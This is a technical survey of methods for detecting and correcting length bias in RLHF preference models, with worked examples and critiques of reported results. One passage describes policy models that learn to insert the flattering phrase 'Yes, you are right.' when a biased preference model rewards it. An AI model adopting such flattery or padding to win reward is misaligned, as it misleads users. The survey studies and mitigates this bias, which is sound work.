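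The study also found a limit that applies to most corrections in training. The implicit scores had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in scores on the trained models' own answers, even for models with the length term. A preference model can therefore look free of length bias on the data used to correct it and still favour length in the new answers that reinforcement learning produces.

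### The same scores at every length

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use a strict definition of length bias, under which a model is biased if changing only an answer's length changes its score. Training directly against this bias would require several versions of each answer at different lengths, which the researchers consider very hard to produce. They instead require scores to be statistically independent of length across the whole dataset, which should be true of a model without this bias.

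To impose it, they divide answers into groups by length and compare the distribution of scores in every two groups. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero when two distributions are the same:

loss = preference loss + λ × (sum of the MMDs between length groups)

This does more than remove a correlation, because the average, spread and shape of the scores must all match across lengths. A conditional version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers, so chosen answers as a group can still score higher. Wang and colleagues call independence only a necessary condition, so a model could satisfy it and still react to length in individual answers.

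The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the Alpaca preference dataset with many different settings. In plots of win rate against answer length, both versions did better than a standard preference model with a length penalty. The researchers also ranked 50 answers to each prompt and found that a larger λ moved shorter answers up the ranking. They interpreted this as a reduction in bias, but raising λ past the point where the ranking became neutral on length would create a bias toward short answers.

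The method gave clearer results for flattery. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. Policy models then produced the phrase 93% of the time with a standard preference model and 20% of the time with the conditional version. The researchers knew that the phrase added nothing because they had inserted it themselves, but they could not assume the same of an extra paragraph in a medical answer.

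### Pairs that isolate length or content

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, try to make the rewritten answers that Wang and colleagues considered too hard to produce. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one and asked GPT-4o-mini for two kinds of rewrite:

- **Same content, different length.** The rewrite adds or removes filler, repetition and wordy phrasing until the answer is about as long as the other answer in the pair.
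- **Same length, different content.** The rewrite removes details or changes facts, for example by turning a singer's "fourth studio album" into his fifth.

The researchers set the original labels aside and had a preference model choose between the answers in each pair. They then replaced one answer with its same-content rewrites and checked whether the choice changed. They classed a pair as length-biased if the choice changed in more than half of these comparisons, and 47% of pairs met this criterion.

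Suppose the model preferred a long answer A to a short answer B, but preferred B once A was shortened to the same length. The new training data then includes one pair in which B beats the shortened A, and another in which the original A beats a version of itself with similar length but damaged content. The final dataset has about 412,000 such pairs.

The method depends on rewrites that change only what they are supposed to change. To check this, Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on the rewrites, using the intended type of edit as the correct answer, and it accepted about 99% of them. This is a weak check, because a classifier can learn to recognise the two styles of editing without detecting that a particular rewrite has lost a warning. "Same length" is also defined loosely, since one of the five length groups runs from 98 to 204 tokens.

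Kim and colleagues compared the resulting preference model with the one they started from and with their own reconstruction of ODIN, all with 3 billion parameters. One test used comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which people had chosen the much shorter answer. The other tests came from RewardBench, a general benchmark of chosen and rejected answers.

| Preference model | People chose the much shorter answer | RewardBench, easy chat | RewardBench, average |
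|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 71.8% | 48.6% |
| ODIN | 46.3% | 49.9% | 49.6% |
| Trained on the rewritten pairs | 49.3% | 49.1% | 50.6% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that they reduced length bias without harming general performance, but the bottom row suggests a less favourable reading. The corrected models no longer have the original's strong bias towards length, but on these tests they do about as well as a model that ignores the answers. The drop on easy chat also suggests that much of the original model's success there came from its bias towards length.

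Other results show that the corrected model did learn something. On a harder benchmark, where guessing gives 25%, its accuracy rose from 36% to 46% on factual questions but fell from 35% to 24% on mathematics. In a standard chatbot test, policy models trained with the rewritten pairs won 31% to 33% of comparisons against a Llama 2 model. The policy model trained with the original preference model won 28%, and its answers were nearly twice as long.

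### What the newer comparisons show

In the same chatbot test, ODIN's policy model wrote answers about as short as those from Kim and colleagues' method but won only 11% of comparisons. That result may exaggerate the difference between the methods, because the researchers trained ODIN's policy model with different software and settings. Zhao and colleagues, whose method fits a curve to the length effect, also got higher win rates than ODIN. When they used ODIN to pick the best of several answers, it mostly shifted the choice towards medium-length answers rather than short ones, which is a fault only if the short answers were better.

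Park and colleagues' length term has also had mixed results. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested it and a plain length penalty in repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation, and found that neither shortened answers much. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how training calculates the likelihood of an answer, so that length has less influence. It reports better results than existing algorithms, with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

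In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that correlation penalties such as ODIN's catch only straight-line relationships, that the product of experts lacks a theoretical justification, and that matching score distributions can erase real differences between groups of answers. They instead train a small network to predict the relative length of two answers from the preference model's internal state, and penalise the preference model when that prediction succeeds. They report better results than earlier corrections on several benchmarks.

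Each of these rankings comes from researchers presenting their own method, and that method came first every time. The rankings are reasonable evidence that ODIN and Park and colleagues' length term are no longer the best available, but weak evidence about what should replace them.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found that none reported enough evidence to show that its correction had worked. They also prove that no measurement on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias to another feature or lowers true quality. Telling them apart requires looking at the answers a policy model gives after training on the corrected scores.

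In their own experiment, they trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted a fixed amount from the score for every 100 tokens. Answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a multiple-choice test alone would not have revealed the damage. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

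### When the better answers are longer

A hypothetical dataset contains 200 answers to the question "Can I take ibuprofen for my back pain?" A physician gives each answer one point for each of four needed items: the dose, the warning about stomach ulcers, the warning about late pregnancy, and advice on when to see a doctor. Half the answers are 60 words long and half are 150.

| Type of answer | Number | Physician's score | Score after removing the correlation |
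|---|---|---|---|
| Short, one item | 50 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Short, two items | 50 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Long, one item and padding | 20 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Long, three items | 30 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Long, four items | 50 | 4 | 2.4 |

The physician's scores have no length bias, because an answer with one needed item gets one point whether it is short or padded. But including more needed items takes more words, so the long answers average 3.1 points and the short ones 1.5, and the correlation between score and length is 0.67.

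ODIN's length loss would penalize that correlation. The simplest way to remove it is to subtract 1.6 points from every long answer, which gives the scores in the last column. The padded answers drop to the bottom, which would look like success, but the long answer with three needed items now scores lower than the short answer with two. Best-of-N selection between them would choose the short answer, which leaves out a warning. The model has overcorrected, marking down longer answers even when they are better.

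Wang and colleagues' penalty would cause a different loss. If the scores keep the right order within each length group, the best half of the long answers must receive the same range of scores as the best half of the short ones. Those long answers all contain four items and those short ones all contain two, so the preference model's scores would no longer distinguish the two types. The conditional version is less strict because it lets chosen answers score higher than rejected ones, but among the chosen answers it would still push short ones with two items towards the same scores as long ones with four.

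A fixed penalty per word can reverse the order of two answers. The long answer with three items scores one point more than the short answer with two, but it has 90 more words. Any penalty above 1/90 of a point per word therefore ranks the short answer higher, whatever the extra words contain.

The mistake is to confuse two kinds of independence. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if an answer's true quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are known. Length meets that condition here, because it adds nothing once we know which items an answer contains. ODIN and the unconditional penalty from Wang and colleagues impose a stronger condition, that length be unrelated to the score even before the items are taken into account. The two conditions match only if needed content is equally common at every length.

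Bucket balancing is safer in this respect. If we pair each long answer with a random short one, the long answer is better in about 80 pairs, the short one in about 10, and the rest are ties. Balancing by removal would keep only 10 of the 80, along with the 10 in which the short answer is better. That discards most of the data, but every remaining label is correct, and the physician's scores would predict all of them. A preference model that reads the content can still learn to prefer the better answer, if 20 pairs are enough.

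Rewritten pairs could in principle do better, by showing the preference model that a short answer with all four items is as good as a long one. But Kim and colleagues' labelling rule can teach the model to prefer a less complete answer. Suppose GPT-4o-mini shortens a four-item answer without losing anything, and the preference model then switches to a short answer with two items. Kim and colleagues treat the model's choice at equal length as a judgement of content, so they would label the two-item answer as the winner, even though the physician would have chosen the four-item answer.

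## How can the length effect be estimated and subtracted?

Developers can also start from a biased preference model, estimate how much length adds to its scores, and subtract that amount. This usually needs little or no new training, and it can bring the correlation between length and score close to zero. Evaluations of language models often use the same idea, adjusting a model's results for the length of its answers. But developers can't tell from scores and lengths alone how much of the correlation is bias. If longer answers also tend to contain more of what readers need, the estimate includes the value of that content, and the correction subtracts it too.

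### Subtracting the average for each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat a preference model's score as a sum of two parts:

score = calibrated score + b(length)

The bias b depends only on the answer's length in characters. It is estimated by finding the average score at each length in a large set of answers that the model has already scored. Answers are then compared by how far each one lies above or below the average for its length. Suppose answers of about 500 characters average 1.2 points and answers of about 1,500 characters average 2.0. A short answer that scores 1.9 is 0.7 above its average, and a long answer that scores 2.3 is only 0.3 above. Subtracting the averages therefore reverses the original ranking, and the short answer wins.

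A reliable average needs many answers, but drawing them from a wide range of lengths would blur the bias. The main version of the method therefore uses locally weighted regression. For each length, it fits a straight line to the scores of answers with similar lengths, giving the most weight to those closest in length, and takes the line's value at that length. It then repeats the fit with less weight on answers whose scores lie far from the line. Calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

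The usual alternative is to subtract a fixed amount per character, such as 0.001 points. Preference models score on very different scales, so the same penalty can be far too strong for one model and have almost no effect on another. The regression avoids this problem because it estimates the length effect from each model's scores.

Huang and colleagues tested the fixed penalty and the regression on 33 preference models with RewardBench. The average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.29 to 0.21 with the penalty and to 0.02 with the regression. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points with the regression, and by 3.1 when they applied the penalty before the regression. The regression lowered accuracy in five models, by about a point at most. The calibration changed fewer decisions in models whose scores originally depended less on length.

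Part of the gain in accuracy comes from the benchmark itself. Always choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on RewardBench, and 90% of the time on its hard chat questions, so a method that favours shorter answers has an advantage there. The researchers also tried multiplying the subtracted amount by a constant, γ:

corrected lead of A over B = original lead − γ × (b(A) − b(B))

The correlation with length nearly disappears at γ = 1, but the average gain on this benchmark was largest at γ = 1.4, where the models are expected to favour short answers.

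### When the relation is curved

Fitting a single straight line and subtracting it can correct scores too much at some lengths and too little at others. Suppose five answers to the same question are equally good, but a preference model scores the shortest a point lower, and length beyond 100 tokens doesn't affect the score. The table shows the result of fitting a straight line to these invented scores and subtracting it.

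| Length (tokens) | Original score | Value of the fitted line | Score minus line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.6 | +0.4 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.8 | +0.2 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 250 | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 |

The corrected scores should all be equal. Instead, the 100-token answer now leads the 250-token answer by 0.6 points, although the model originally scored them the same. The shortest answer is still 0.8 points behind the 100-token one. Yet the corrected scores have a correlation of exactly zero with length, so anyone who checked only the correlation would conclude that the correction worked.

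Zhao and colleagues found a curve much like this one in real scores. They first trained an ordinary preference model without correcting its length bias. They then trained a small neural network to predict the model's scores from length alone. The predicted score rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then stayed nearly flat or, in some cases, fell slightly.

In the last stage they continue to train the preference model with an extra penalty:

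loss = preference loss + |corr(score, score predicted from length)|

This method resembles ODIN's length loss, but it applies the penalty to the fitted curve instead of to length itself, so it can also detect a nonlinear relation. Training switches between the two networks every eight steps, which lets the curve adjust as the preference model changes.

The researchers trained preference models on dialogues, starting from Qwen and Gemma language models. They measured accuracy separately on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer and pairs where people had chosen the shorter one.

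| Preference model | All pairs | People chose the longer answer | People chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen, after bias fitting | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma, standard | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma, after bias fitting | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as the difference between the last two columns. The bias fell from 24 points to 8 for Qwen and from 33 to 3 for Gemma. Zhao and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy on longer chosen answers is no real loss, because a model can get all of those pairs right just by counting words. That is a fair point, but the table can't show whether the model only lost lucky guesses or also gives less credit for useful detail.

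In a separate test on everyday instructions, correcting for length didn't seem to make the chosen answers worse. When the corrected Qwen preference model picked the best of eight answers, its choices averaged 543 characters, compared with 638 for the standard model. GPT-4 preferred the corrected model's choices to a fixed set of reference answers 76% of the time, compared with 74% for the standard model's choices.

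The researchers describe the calibration by Huang and colleagues as a linear method, but it fits a series of local lines, which can follow a curve. How closely they follow it depends on how many answers each line covers. On RewardBench, each line used nine tenths of the data, which would smooth out a sharp bend. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with a fixed penalty and ODIN but not with this calibration, so their results don't show which of the two methods works better.

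### One curve for many questions

Both methods fit a single curve to answers from many prompts, which can introduce a bias. Suppose two answers about the capital of Peru have 100 and 150 characters and both score 1, while two answers about mortgages have 300 and 350 characters and both score 3. Length doesn't affect the score within either question. But a line fitted to all four points rises by about 0.009 points per character, so subtracting that line puts the shorter answer to each question almost half a point ahead.

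Fein and colleagues found this problem when they applied the calibration to five preference models, using 64 answers to each of 512 everyday prompts. As intended, the calibration cut the average size of the correlation over all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But the average size of the correlation within a prompt rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. In the smallest Skywork model, the within-prompt correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so a slight preference for longer answers became a stronger preference for shorter ones. This calibration could therefore do more harm than good in best-of-N selection.

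### Removing a direction inside the model

Fein and colleagues avoid fitting a curve by changing the preference model's internal state. Just before the final layer produces a score, the model represents the whole answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers collect these lists for verbose and concise correct solutions to the same mathematics problems, then take the difference between the two averages:

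p = (average h of verbose solutions − average h of concise solutions), scaled to length 1

This is called a difference-of-means probe. It gives a direction in which the internal state tends to move when a solution becomes more verbose. To correct a new answer, they remove the part of h that lies along this direction:

corrected h = h − α × (p · h) × p

The dot product p · h is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and it measures how far h extends along p. With α = 1, the correction removes all of h's component along p, and the final layer calculates the score from what remains. This removal is called null-space projection.

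The final layer usually computes a weighted sum, so we can work out what the projection does to the score. If w is its list of weights,

corrected score = score − α × (p · h) × (w · p)

The last factor, w · p, is positive if the model rewards verbosity and negative if it penalises it. In a model that penalises verbosity, the projection therefore raises the scores of verbose answers relative to concise ones. The same procedure can correct either bias without the researchers knowing its direction beforehand. For most models in best-of-N tests, the projection also brought the correlation within a prompt closer to zero than the calibration did.

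However, p captures every average difference between the two sets of solutions, including the extra explanation in the verbose ones. For everyday prompts, the researchers built the probe from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt, without controlling for content. If the longest answers to a medical question usually include more warnings, the projection could also remove some of the model's reward for warnings.

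*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) introduces CIRM, a method that adjusts individual neurons in the reward model to reduce length bias. CIRM records each neuron's activity at the end of the answer in 500 examples from RewardBench, then selects the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly, positively or negatively, with answer length. When the model scores a new answer, CIRM sets these neurons to their median values from the examples, so their activity no longer varies between answers. It does the same for paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt.

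Most of the selected neurons are in the model's early layers, which suggests that they respond to surface features more than to meaning. The method changes 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a small preference model, and fewer than 0.1% in FsfairX, a larger one. The table compares this method with the local regression. Its last column shows how often each preference model chose the longer answer when labelling new training pairs.

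| Preference model | Accuracy, better answer longer | Accuracy, better answer shorter | Longer answer chosen for new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, uncorrected | 89.9% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| GRM, local regression | 90.6% | 88.4% | 52.7% |
| GRM, CIRM | 90.2% | 89.4% | 51.7% |
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 95.1% | 77.9% | 63.2% |
| FsfairX, local regression | 93.5% | 86.0% | 41.7% |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 95.3% | 78.0% | 63.4% |

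Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that CIRM doesn't gain accuracy on one kind of pair by losing it on the other. But for FsfairX, which has by far the stronger length bias, this is because CIRM changes almost nothing. They suspect that it edits too few neurons in this model. CIRM also made little difference to policy models trained on FsfairX's labels. Llama 3's answers averaged 2,368 characters with the original labels, 2,345 with CIRM and 1,929 with the local regression.

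The regression has the opposite problem. In the researchers' tests on the RM-Bench benchmark, it mostly replaced FsfairX's preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones. RM-Bench has an easy part, where the better answer has the more elaborate style, and a hard part, where the better answer is plainer. The regression raised FsfairX's accuracy on the hard part from 50% to 80% but lowered it on the easy part from 88% to 60%.

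### Comparing answers as if they were equally long

Evaluations have a similar problem when an LLM judge prefers long answers. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 everyday instructions. One GPT-4 model both writes the reference answers and acts as the judge, comparing the tested model's answers with its own. The share of comparisons that the tested model wins is its win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) ask what this win rate would be if each answer were as long as the reference answer. For each tested model, they fit a regression to the judge's choices:

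P(tested model wins) = σ(m + φ × tanh(d / s) + k × g)

The term m is the model's general strength compared with the reference, d is the length difference, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the fitted effect of length. Because tanh levels off, a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, g, and how much that difficulty affects this model, k.

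To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. Suppose m is 0.2, φ is 1, every answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference, and the instruction term is zero. The predicted win rate is then 72% with the length term and 55% without it.

The method estimates how the judge would rate an answer that kept its other qualities but lost its extra length, without anyone shortening the answer or asking the judge to reread it. This makes sense if the extra words are padding. But if they are needed to warn about stomach ulcers, there may be no shorter answer with the same qualities. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes we want to compare answers as if they were the same length.

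The regression also depends on variation in length. If a model's answers are always longer than the reference by about the same amount, the length term is nearly constant, and its effect can't be separated from the model's general strength. A small penalty on φ then shifts most of the effect into m. The researchers added this penalty to prevent cheating. When they cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left unchanged only the strong ones that were about as long as the reference, the regression attributed the losses to shortness. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it.

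The adjustment worked well for ordinary use. GPT-4's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% when the prompt asked for concise answers to 64.3% when it asked for detailed ones, and the adjustment narrowed that range to 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 language models, the rank correlation with human votes in Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with so few models the improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

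Hu and colleagues replaced the adjustment with a comparison between answers of similar length. For their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each instruction, one in each length range from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares each new answer with the reference in the same range. The researchers repeated their earlier comparisons of brief and detailed answers using these matched references, again with both people and GPT-4 as judges. The table gives the win rates with both kinds of reference and adds a third kind of answer.

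| Answers | People, ordinary references | GPT-4, ordinary references | Length-controlled win rate | People, matched references | GPT-4, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, with a request for relevance and logic | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled win rate is unreliable because it is so far from the human choices in the first column. Those choices are between answers of different lengths, which the adjustment isn't meant to predict. The human choices with matched references are a fairer comparison. Measured against them, the length-controlled win rate is off by 2 to 10 points and the raw win rate by 10 to 14, so the regression moves the results in the right direction, though less accurately than the matched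 comparison.

Matching lengths also has a drawback, because it shows which answer uses its length better but not which length was right. If a language model answers a simple question in 900 words, its answer is compared only with other 900-word answers, so it isn't penalized for wasting the reader's time. Similarly, if a 100-word medical answer leaves out a warning, the reference answer may have left it out too for lack of space, and the comparison would then miss the omission.

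Both kinds of control remain in use. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the AlpacaEval regression to answers tailored to individual users. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) keeps only human-written summaries of 95 to 105 words and prompts language models for 100-word summaries. This is reasonable for a task where the user can set the length. HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, uses a simpler linear adjustment.

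### Why scores and lengths aren't enough

Any curve fitted to scores and lengths has to account for two things at once:

average score at a length = average quality at that length + bias at that length

The data show only the total score, which combines true quality with the length effect. To separate the two, Huang and colleagues assume that true quality is, on average, the same at every length. They consider this reasonable for a general set of prompts but not for special ones, such as a set in which every prompt asks for a concise answer.

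In the ibuprofen example from the previous section, the physician's scores averaged 3.1 for the long answers and 1.5 for the short ones. If a preference model agrees with the physician except that it adds one point to every long answer, its averages are 4.1 and 1.5. Of the 2.6-point gap, 1.6 points come from needed content and one point from bias, but the calibration subtracts all 2.6. As before, a long answer with three needed items ends up below a short answer with two.

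The right correction would use a γ of about 0.38, which subtracts only one point. But nobody could find that number from the scores, because an unbiased model would produce the same averages if the long answers really were 2.6 points better. More data or a more flexible curve wouldn't help. The steep rise that Zhao and colleagues found below 100 tokens might mostly reflect better answers, since a 20-token answer often leaves out something important. They also note that people often favour more detailed answers, and that the right correlation between length and preference may not be zero.

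Regression has the same weakness when length is part of the effect being measured. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) tested whether removing an "empathy" direction from a Gemma language model made its answers less empathetic. A GPT-4o judge's score for one kind of empathy fell by 0.40 points, but the judge gave about 0.67 points more for every additional 100 words. After the researchers controlled for length and prompt, the drop was 0.13 and no longer statistically significant. But if the answers became shorter because they lost their sympathetic sentences, controlling for length would hide a real loss of empathy. The researchers therefore relied more on a classifier that did not reward length, and its scores still fell after the adjustment.

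Human ratings can help separate length bias from the credit that longer texts deserve. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated ratings of requests written by language learners. Longer requests are often more appropriate because polite explanations take extra words, so accurate ratings should rise somewhat with length. The paper therefore subtracts the human rating from the language model's rating and tests whether the difference grows with length. In the simulation, the language model's ratings rose by 0.23 points more than the human ratings for every 9.5 extra words. A correction could remove this excess and keep the rise found in the human ratings.

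Physicians' ratings could serve the same purpose for medical answers, but they would need to be on a scale comparable to the preference model's scores. If the model gave two points for every point from a physician, its scores would rise faster with length than the physicians' ratings, even without length bias. The physicians' own preferences about length would also become part of the standard.

Another option is to test content and wordiness separately. *Penalizing Length* (2025) does this for automatic measures of translation quality, adding correct content in one test and changing only the wordiness in another. This is harder with open-ended medical or legal answers, because someone has to check that each shorter version still contains every condition and warning. That check requires much of the expert work that a correction based only on scores and lengths was meant to avoid.

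## Do corrected models still pick the better answer in general tests?

After a correction for length, most preference models pick the better answer on general benchmarks about as often as before, and some do so more often. But several corrections have kept the average steady while making models better at recognising good short answers and worse at recognising good long ones. Some recent preference models, whose developers tried to remove the preference for long answers, often reject correct answers that are wordy. The clearest evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics.

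### What a correction has to preserve

Testing whether a correction preserves a model's judgement requires pairs of answers with trusted labels, meaning that someone has established which answer is better on grounds other than length, for instance with an answer key or a careful expert review. Allowing for chance, the model should agree with these labels at least as often as it did before the correction, both on pairs where the longer answer is better and on pairs where the shorter one is, not just over all pairs combined.

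Suppose we have 100 such pairs, and a correction changes the number of right choices as follows.

| | Pairs | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is better | 60 | 55 | 45 |
| Shorter answer is better | 40 | 15 | 30 |
| All pairs | 100 | 70 | 75 |

The correction succeeds by the usual measures. Overall agreement rises by five points. Accuracy was 92% on pairs where the longer answer is better and 38% on the others, and is now 75% on both, which closes the gap that some researchers use to measure length bias. But the model now rejects 15 of the better long answers, up from five.

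Zhao and colleagues' argument about lucky guesses applies here. A model that only counted words would get all 60 of the longer-is-better pairs right, so the uncorrected model may have got the 10 lost pairs right because of length alone. Pairs of roughly equal length help to check this. If the uncorrected model is right on 75% of them, that is about how well it does without help from length, and the correction has only removed that help. If it is right on 90%, the correction has probably made it mark down better answers that it could otherwise have identified. The check is rough, because pairs of equal length may be easier or harder than the rest.

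Lucky guesses are still useful when the longer answer is usually better. If it were better in 90% of pairs, the same two success rates would give 86% agreement before the correction and 75% after it. The correction lowers agreement whenever the longer answer is better in more than about 69% of pairs. A general benchmark may fall below that level and a set of medical questions above it, so the same correction could raise agreement on the benchmark and lower it on the medical questions.

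### Averages that hide a loss

Shinoda and colleagues report that local regression raised the FsfairX preference model's overall accuracy on RewardBench from 86.7% to 90.1%, and that a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character raised it to 89.7%. With either correction, accuracy on pairs where the better answer was longer fell from 95.1% to 93.5%, a small loss that still means about a third more errors on those pairs.

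On RM-Bench, the shifts were much larger. As described earlier, the regression lowered FsfairX's score by 29 points on the easy part and raised it by 30 on the hard part. Its overall score barely changed (71.33% before and 71.28% after), so someone who saw only that number would have concluded that the correction did nothing. For GRM, the smaller preference model, overall accuracy rose by a point while accuracy on the easy part fell from 86.7% to 69.5%. The fixed penalty had a smaller effect on FsfairX, lowering its score by six points on the easy part and raising it by ten on the hard part.

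Corrections during training can have the same effect. ODIN and the bias-fitting method of Zhao and colleagues both gained accuracy where people had chosen the shorter answer and lost some where they had chosen the longer one. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a study by Bu and colleagues in which two training corrections lowered overall accuracy. However, human choices in general datasets aren't fully reliable labels, because length may have influenced the people who made them.

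### Newer models that mark down long correct answers

The mathematics test by Fein and colleagues avoids that problem because the correct answers are known. Each preference model had to choose between an incorrect solution and a correct one, which was either concise or verbose. The incorrect and concise correct solutions came from 100 attempts at each problem by Llama 3.1 8B, which also wrote the verbose versions.

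The table shows how often the models chose correctly before and after the researchers applied a projection, which removes the direction in a model's internal state that separates verbose solutions from concise ones.

| Preference model | Concise correct answer, before | Concise, after | Verbose correct answer, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
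| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |

The projection cut DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose answers by 37 points. DeBERTa was already at chance on the concise pairs, so the correct choices it lost were lucky guesses. The projection closed the gap between concise and verbose answers, but the model still couldn't do the task. A small gap is therefore useful evidence only if accuracy is also high.

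The four newer models are overcorrected. Their developers curated the training data to remove a preference for verbose answers, but the models now often choose a concise wrong solution over a wordy correct one.

In the AllenAI model, which was the worst affected, the projection raised accuracy on verbose answers from 56.2% to 75.5%. This closed about three quarters of the gap to the model's 81.2% accuracy on concise answers, without lowering the latter. The recovery suggests that most of the loss came from verbosity, or from something that regularly accompanied it in the rewrites, rather than from scattered mistakes by the rewriting model. The two Skywork Qwen models also recovered most of their losses. Skywork Llama improved by only two points, which isn't statistically significant.

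Fein and colleagues suggest that the curated data caused the reversal. That is plausible, since all four models trained on curated data show the reversal and DeBERTa doesn't. But those four models are also newer than DeBERTa and differ from it in size and design. Training the same model with and without the curation would be a firmer test.

The experiment also covers only one of the two groups of pairs needed to show preservation. The researchers lengthened the correct solutions but not the incorrect ones, so a model can do well on the verbose pairs just by rewarding length, as DeBERTa did. In the newer models, the projection works by raising the scores of verbose answers relative to concise ones, and it would probably do the same for a verbose answer that was wrong. Pairing long incorrect solutions with short correct ones would test whether the repaired models still prefer the correct solution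 when the incorrect one is longer.

### How longer answers can score higher in a model that penalises wordiness

On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, all four newer models still tend to give longer answers higher scores. This need not contradict the mathematics results, because a model can penalise wordiness and still score longer answers higher on average.

Suppose a preference model gives one point for each useful fact and subtracts 0.2 points for every 100 words. A 100-word answer with one useful fact scores 0.8, and a 300-word answer with three scores 2.4. Among ordinary answers like these, longer ones score higher because they contain more useful facts. Padding the one-fact answer to 300 words changes only its length, and its score falls to 0.4. Differences between prompts can also add to the overall correlation between length and score, as with the questions about Peru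 and mortgages.

So the projection had to move the newer models' correlations in what looks like the wrong direction. On RewardBench 2, it lowered DeBERTa's correlation from 0.61 to 0.07 but raised the AllenAI model's from 0.37 to 0.44. A developer who judged corrections by this correlation alone would have rejected the one that helped the AllenAI model recognise correct answers.

### What a five-point margin allows

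Fein and colleagues checked whether the projection had made the models worse at choosing good answers in general. They measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, where most questions have one good answer and three worse ones, so guessing is right about 25% of the time. They also ran two best-of-N tests, in which each preference model picked one of 64 answers written by a small Llama model. In the test on everyday instructions, the win rate compares the corrected model's picks with the uncorrected model's, so 50% means no change.

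| Preference model | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Everyday instructions, win rate | Mathematics, correct picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 26.4% → 24.2% | 54.4% | 32.8% → 36.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 79.8% → 77.9% | 46.2% | 71.5% → 71.3% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 89.4% → 89.5% | 51.5% | 68.3% → 68.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 85.4% → 85.4% | 51.7% | 71.9% → 71.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 69.8% → 69.0% | 51.8% | 65.8% → 65.7% |

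Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. To decide whether a loss like this matters, the researchers used a non-inferiority test with a margin of five percentage points. The test assumes that the correction lowers accuracy by at least five points, and the correction passes only if the data are strong evidence against that assumption. The projection passed for all five models.

The researchers chose five points because that is roughly the spread between the five best models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. This margin is generous, since a model could drop from first place to about fifth and still come close to passing. Skywork Llama gets 10.6% of the questions wrong, so a five-point loss would increase its errors by nearly half. The actual losses were well within the margin, at 2.2 points for DeBERTa, which was already close to guessing, and 1.9 for the AllenAI model.

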